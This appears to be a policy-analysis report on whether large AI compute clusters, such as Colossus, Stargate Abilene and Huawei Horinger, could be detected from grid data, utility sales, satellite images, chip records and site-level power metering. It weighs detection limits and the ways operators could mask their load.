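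Huawei's site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia is the smallest of the five. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 170 MW and projects 351 MW for early 2028. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW for a site in Nebraska with three buildings of 79 MW each.

SpaceXAI, also known as xAI, owns two sites in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the older one at 340 MW, which roughly fits with the AI developer Anthropic saying it rents more than 300 MW there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave 946 MW for the newer one in August 2026, while an undated Epoch AI overview gives 1,246 MW. The newer site is still growing, so both figures could be right, but they differ by 300 MW, almost the size of the older site.

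Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW for the Texas site where OpenAI runs models on Oracle's chips. This estimate is probably more reliable than most because Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building, including cooling. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

A site needs power for cooling as well as computing, so Epoch AI normally estimates its peak power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. The next table uses the same multipliers.

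| Site | IT power | Range (factor of 1.4) | With cooling | Average demand, local area | Average demand, wider region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 120–240 MW | 240 MW | – | 55 GW |
| Google Omaha | 237 MW | 170–330 MW | 285 MW | 1.4 GW | 32 GW |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 240–480 MW | 475 MW | 1.5 GW | 18 GW |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 590–1,150 MW | 1,150 MW | 1.5 GW | 56 GW |
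| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 675–1,325 MW | 1,325 MW | 1.5 GW | 18 GW |

The demand figures are round numbers. The local areas are the service areas of the Omaha and Memphis city utilities and, for Abilene, the western zone of the Texas grid, using demand from before its largest data centres arrived. The wider regions are Inner Mongolia, the central US grid that includes Nebraska, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and the whole Texas grid. Even Colossus 2 equals about 0.3 percent of average US demand.

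These power figures are also capacities, and average use is lower. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimate that very large US data centres draw about 58 percent of their capacity on average, with alternative estimates from 48 to 70 percent. Many of those sites serve ordinary cloud customers, and AI clusters probably run closer to full capacity. At 58 percent, Google's Omaha site would average 165 MW instead of 285 MW, and a 100 MW cluster would add an average of 58 MW to the recorded load.

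### What the records would have shown

An inspector with readings from a site's own substation could have detected any of the five clusters on its first day, though the readings would not have included power generated on site. An intelligence service with partial data might have seen less. Colossus 1, for example, has three substations that came into use at different times, so the log from one could have understated the load considerably.

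Google Omaha is probably the easiest cluster to notice in public data. EIA's hourly data include a separate series for the Omaha utility, whose average demand is close to Maine's. In Maine, a 90-day comparison could detect about 50 MW if the analyst knew when the load began. Each Google building would add as much as 95 MW, including cooling. The first opened in about April 2024, so a rise could have been clear by July.

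But Epoch AI inferred that opening date from satellite images, and Google may have installed the chips gradually. Someone who missed the separate steps could still have noticed their combined effect in the utility's annual sales. A 285 MW load running all year would use 2.5 TWh, about a fifth of the utility's total.

Stargate Abilene would be just as clear in data for a small enough area. The Texas grid operator publishes hourly demand for eight zones, and a single Abilene building could add about a tenth to demand in the western zone. All the buildings together would add only 2 percent to the total for the whole Texas grid. The detection limits calculated earlier were about 3 percent of average demand for New England and nearly 5 percent for PJM, so an analyst with only the Texas total would probably miss the site.

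Colossus 1 would be harder to notice because TVA reports a single hourly total for its whole area. If that total is as predictable as New England's, the detection limit is about 550 MW. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, cites a document from the Memphis utility showing that the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid in May 2025 and had asked for another 150 MW. Even the combined 300 MW would be below that limit.

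Colossus 1's load would show clearly in the Memphis utility's annual sales, since 300 MW is about a fifth of the utility's average demand. But the cluster started up in September 2024, and the final figures for its first full year would have appeared only in autumn 2026.

No routine public electricity record would be enough to detect Huawei's site. Including cooling, the site adds 0.4 percent to Inner Mongolia's demand, which is below the detection limit of around 1.5 GW for the province's annual total. A foreign observer would need internal grid data or satellite images.

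Reported losses would reveal none of the five, because a site that pays for its electricity hardly changes the loss rate.

### Results for three sizes of cluster

The next table combines these results with the earlier detection limits. For hourly demand and the shared substation, the lower end of each range assumes the analyst knows when the load began. The upper end is 2.6 times as high, because the invented region's limit rose by that factor when the analyst had to search 50 regions for a year and allow for drift. For the utility and the province, the range covers prediction errors of one to three percentage points.

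"Yes" means that the load is above the whole range, "perhaps" that it falls inside it and "no" that it is below it.

| Record | Smallest detectable load | 100 MW | 300 MW | 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter at a substation serving only the cluster | Under 5 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes | First day |
| Substation with 500 MW of other customers | 25–65 MW | Yes | Yes | Yes | Days to 3 months |
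| Hourly demand, area averaging 1.3 GW | 50–130 MW | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | 3 months |
| Hourly demand, area averaging 15 GW | 450–1,150 MW | No | No | Perhaps | 3 months |
| Hourly demand, PJM (89 GW) | 4.3–11 GW | No | No | No | – |
| Annual sales, utility averaging 1.5 GW | 40–125 MW | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Up to 21 months |
| Annual total, province averaging 55 GW | 1.5–4.6 GW | No | No | No | – |
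| Annual total, China | At least 10 GW | No | No | No | – |
| Loss rate, 20 GW province, if nobody records the load | From 120 MW | No | Yes | Yes | A year or more |

In public data, detecting a cluster depends about as much on the size of the area covered as on the size of the cluster. An analyst could easily detect a 300 MW cluster in Omaha's data but would miss it in TVA's.

Commercial clusters have often grown in large steps. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 rose from 35 to 139 MW in three weeks in August and September 2024. Colossus 2 went from 490 MW in April 2026 to 946 MW in June. Both increases would have been much easier to detect than the gradual ramps discussed earlier. But the clusters' owner was competing with other AI companies and wanted the chips running as soon as possible. A government building in secret might add load more slowly.

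### The same load holds more and more computing

An AI agreement would normally limit computing, not electricity, and the amount of computing per megawatt varies a lot. Huawei's site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 2.1 kW of IT power. Abilene has about 1,019,000, or one for every 0.8 kW. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW with Huawei's mix of chips and 81 MW with Abilene's. A country that can't get the most efficient chips would need a larger load for the same computing, which makes its clusters easier to notice.

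The ratio of computing to power also changes quickly at a single site. Google's first Omaha building, at 79 MW, held about 40,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in 2024. Epoch AI expects a fifth building with the same power to hold about 400,000 in 2028. An analyst whose detection limit stayed at 79 MW could then miss ten times as much computing as in 2024. The projection depends on guesses about which chips Google will use, but it is clear that computing per megawatt is rising.

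### Power that never reaches the utility

All the results in the table are for clusters that draw their power from the grid, but two of the biggest AI companies already use on-site generation at the sites above.

Colossus 1 started up four months after the first mobile generators arrived. By May 2025, it had an estimated 278 MW of IT power, or about 390 MW with cooling, and the utility was supplying 150 MW. At full load, the site would have needed another 130 to 240 MW from its own generators. An analyst with the Memphis utility's complete accounts could have missed more than half of the cluster's load.

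Other official records may not promptly show what grid data miss. The Southern Environmental Law Center said that it flew over Colossus 1 in spring 2025 and found dozens of gas turbines, most of them running, although the site had no air permit for them. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that didn't need one. The site received its permit in July 2025, ten months after it started up.

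Colossus 2's turbines stand on the site of a former power station across the state border in Mississippi, and dedicated lines carry their electricity to the data centre. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the installed generation could support about 900 MW of IT power. If the turbines supplied all its power, a site of almost a gigawatt would add nothing to demand on TVA's grid. Abilene runs partly on local gas generation and partly on grid power, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

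Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively simple way to avoid power monitoring at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make it normal. A site with its own turbines would then be less suspicious, and an analyst using only utility data would miss more of the industry each year.

Turbines are hard to hide from satellites, however. Satellite images of Colossus 2 showed cleared land in February 2025, and turbines and 121 chillers in September, a month before Epoch AI believes the first chips came online. The images would therefore have revealed the project months before it could appear in any electricity record. Analysts can also use images to correct what companies say about themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with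 images for Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies.

### What an ordinary-looking record leaves open

Total demand may hardly change if one large customer leaves as another arrives. Because of this, and the slow growth and false reporting discussed earlier, the absence of a detectable rise is weaker evidence against a new load than the table might suggest. An ordinary-looking record mainly rules out a load that arrived fairly quickly, drew its power from the grid and was reported honestly.

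An observer who wants to rule out more than that needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same records. Satellite images, chip sales and interviews are useful because a false demand figure doesn't change them.

### How many other loads look the same

An inspector who finds an unexplained steady load still has to identify its source. Koopmanschap and Barten, who judged that 10 MW would not stand out as AI, list smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital campuses among the other possible sources. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many corporate and Chinese sites. Even this limited search for the source requires the cooperation of the utility, which has the customer records.

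These sources don't give counts for 100 MW or 1 GW, but rough ones can be estimated for the United States. The 403 data centres that Guidi and colleagues list average 39.9 MW and total 16.1 GW, so at most 161 of them could reach 100 MW. Half have 36 MW or less, so the real number is probably a few dozen. The mines on EIA's list might add 30 to 50, and smelters, chip factories, refineries and chemical plants might add another 50 to 150. The total is perhaps 100 to 300 candidates at 100 MW.

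Very few US sites draw 1 GW. Epoch AI's overview lists two with more than 1 GW of IT power, Colossus 2 and an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Abilene passes 1 GW once cooling is included. All the aluminium smelters in the United States together draw only about 1 GW, so an unexplained gigawatt at a single American site would be strong evidence of a data centre. There are perhaps five to ten candidates nationwide.

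China has many more heavy industrial plants. It produces around 44 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 68 GW on average. A smelter that draws 1 GW produces about 650,000 tonnes a year, so China could have at most 68 of that size and probably has about 20. Other industries would bring the number of candidates at 1 GW to a few dozen. At 100 MW, there are probably several hundred and possibly more than a thousand.

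| Size of load | Candidates in the United States | Candidates in China |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100–300 | Several hundred or more |
| 1 GW | 5–10 | A few dozen |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Some of the industrial plants also have their own power stations, which makes them harder to count from grid data.

Satellite images would quickly eliminate many of the candidates. A smelter has very long halls, while a data centre usually has rows of cooling units and backup generators outside. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and that the four it missed were all 3.2 MW or smaller. The sample was small, and nobody had tried to disguise the buildings.

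This check would leave the inspector mostly with data centres and mines, and images are much less helpful for telling an AI cluster from an ordinary cloud site. Location may not distinguish them either. According to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, the development zone around Huawei's site contains 62 computing centres. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW AI site, possibly used by ByteDance, elsewhere in the province. An analyst who traced 200 MW to Inner Mongolia would have to consider at least two AI sites of about that size, besides any secret one.

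Chip sales also limit what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owner. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At roughly 1 kW each, a million chips would draw about 1 GW. Sales records therefore can't yet rule out a hidden cluster at the top of this range, although one owner would need to have acquired almost all the missing chips.

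### Looking for training in a site's power

Once inspectors have located a suspicious site and have permission to enter, they could install a fast power meter. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed to find the rhythm of a training run worked well only when each meter reading covered no more than about half a second. When each reading averaged power over a full second, the detector caught 32 percent of training runs, down from nearly all of them. Even most control-room measurements are too slow for this detector.

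The rhythm also drifts as chips overheat or network links slow down. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98 percent of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 percent when it varied by about 0.4 cycles a second. The detector uses a method from sonar to track the changing rhythm, and still found every run at that level of drift.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to disguise their training. Most attempts hardly affected the detector. The most effective one left 13 percent of runs undetected after a day of monitoring, but in a small training test it nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

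The day-long test has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per site. If inspectors used it at 200 sites that weren't training anything, they would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm. That would be manageable, as long as real sites behave like the simulated ones.

These results may not hold at real sites, because all the site-level power data came from a model. The training part of that model uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the part for *inference* (running a finished model for users) themselves and haven't compared it with real sites. The only hardware tests used a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. These tests measured how much some of the disguises slowed training, and how much extra computing the most effective ones needed for a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

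Processing a large batch of users' requests could also cause a false alarm, and the A100's own power controls produced a slow oscillation when no training was running. Large battery installations like the one at Colossus 2 might instead hide training from a meter at the site entrance by smoothing out the power swings. If they did, inspectors would need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

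### How much computing a power reading leaves open

Inspectors at a site its owner has declared might want to know how much computing took place, not just whether it included training. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work could be consistent with a given power reading. The measurements come from A100 chips tested one at a time, and the paper has no equivalent result for a whole data centre.

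The energy needed for one arithmetic operation varies. On the A100, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the data. If inspectors can confirm that the declared work used a common 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19. The chip's background consumption is also uncertain by about 41 watts.

An example from the paper's figures has a chip that can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a declared workload that uses 42 percent of this capacity. The uncertainty in the energy of the declared work is

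0.42 × 312 × (2.19 − 1.10) = 143 watts

Adding the 41 watts of background uncertainty gives 184 watts that the inspectors can't assign to anything in particular. The cheapest operation that Kimpson and colleagues allow for uses 0.51 trillionths of a joule, so 184 watts could pay for

184 ÷ 0.51 = 361 trillion operations a second

This is 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. It can exceed 1 because undeclared work could use a faster number format.

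The figure of 1.16 is an upper limit that assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once, which may be impossible. In a direct test, Kimpson and colleagues produced two runs that used the same total energy, although one included undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true maximum for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

If 0.41 also applied to a whole data centre, a declared 300 MW site could do as much undeclared computing as a separate 123 MW cluster. The grid operator might not see any added load, because the site would already have permission to use the power. Nobody has shown that the result scales up this way, but it suggests that a site's electricity use is a poor measure of its computing.

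Additional checks could lower the upper limit. Repeating the declared work on the inspectors' own chips would reduce it from 1.16 to about 0.34, but only if the inspectors also knew how fast the site's chips were running. Otherwise the limit would stay near 1, and no method for measuring that speed independently is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues get a limit of 0.059 by also assuming that the undeclared work resembles one of two AI workloads they measured and that the chip's background consumption stays within a narrower range.
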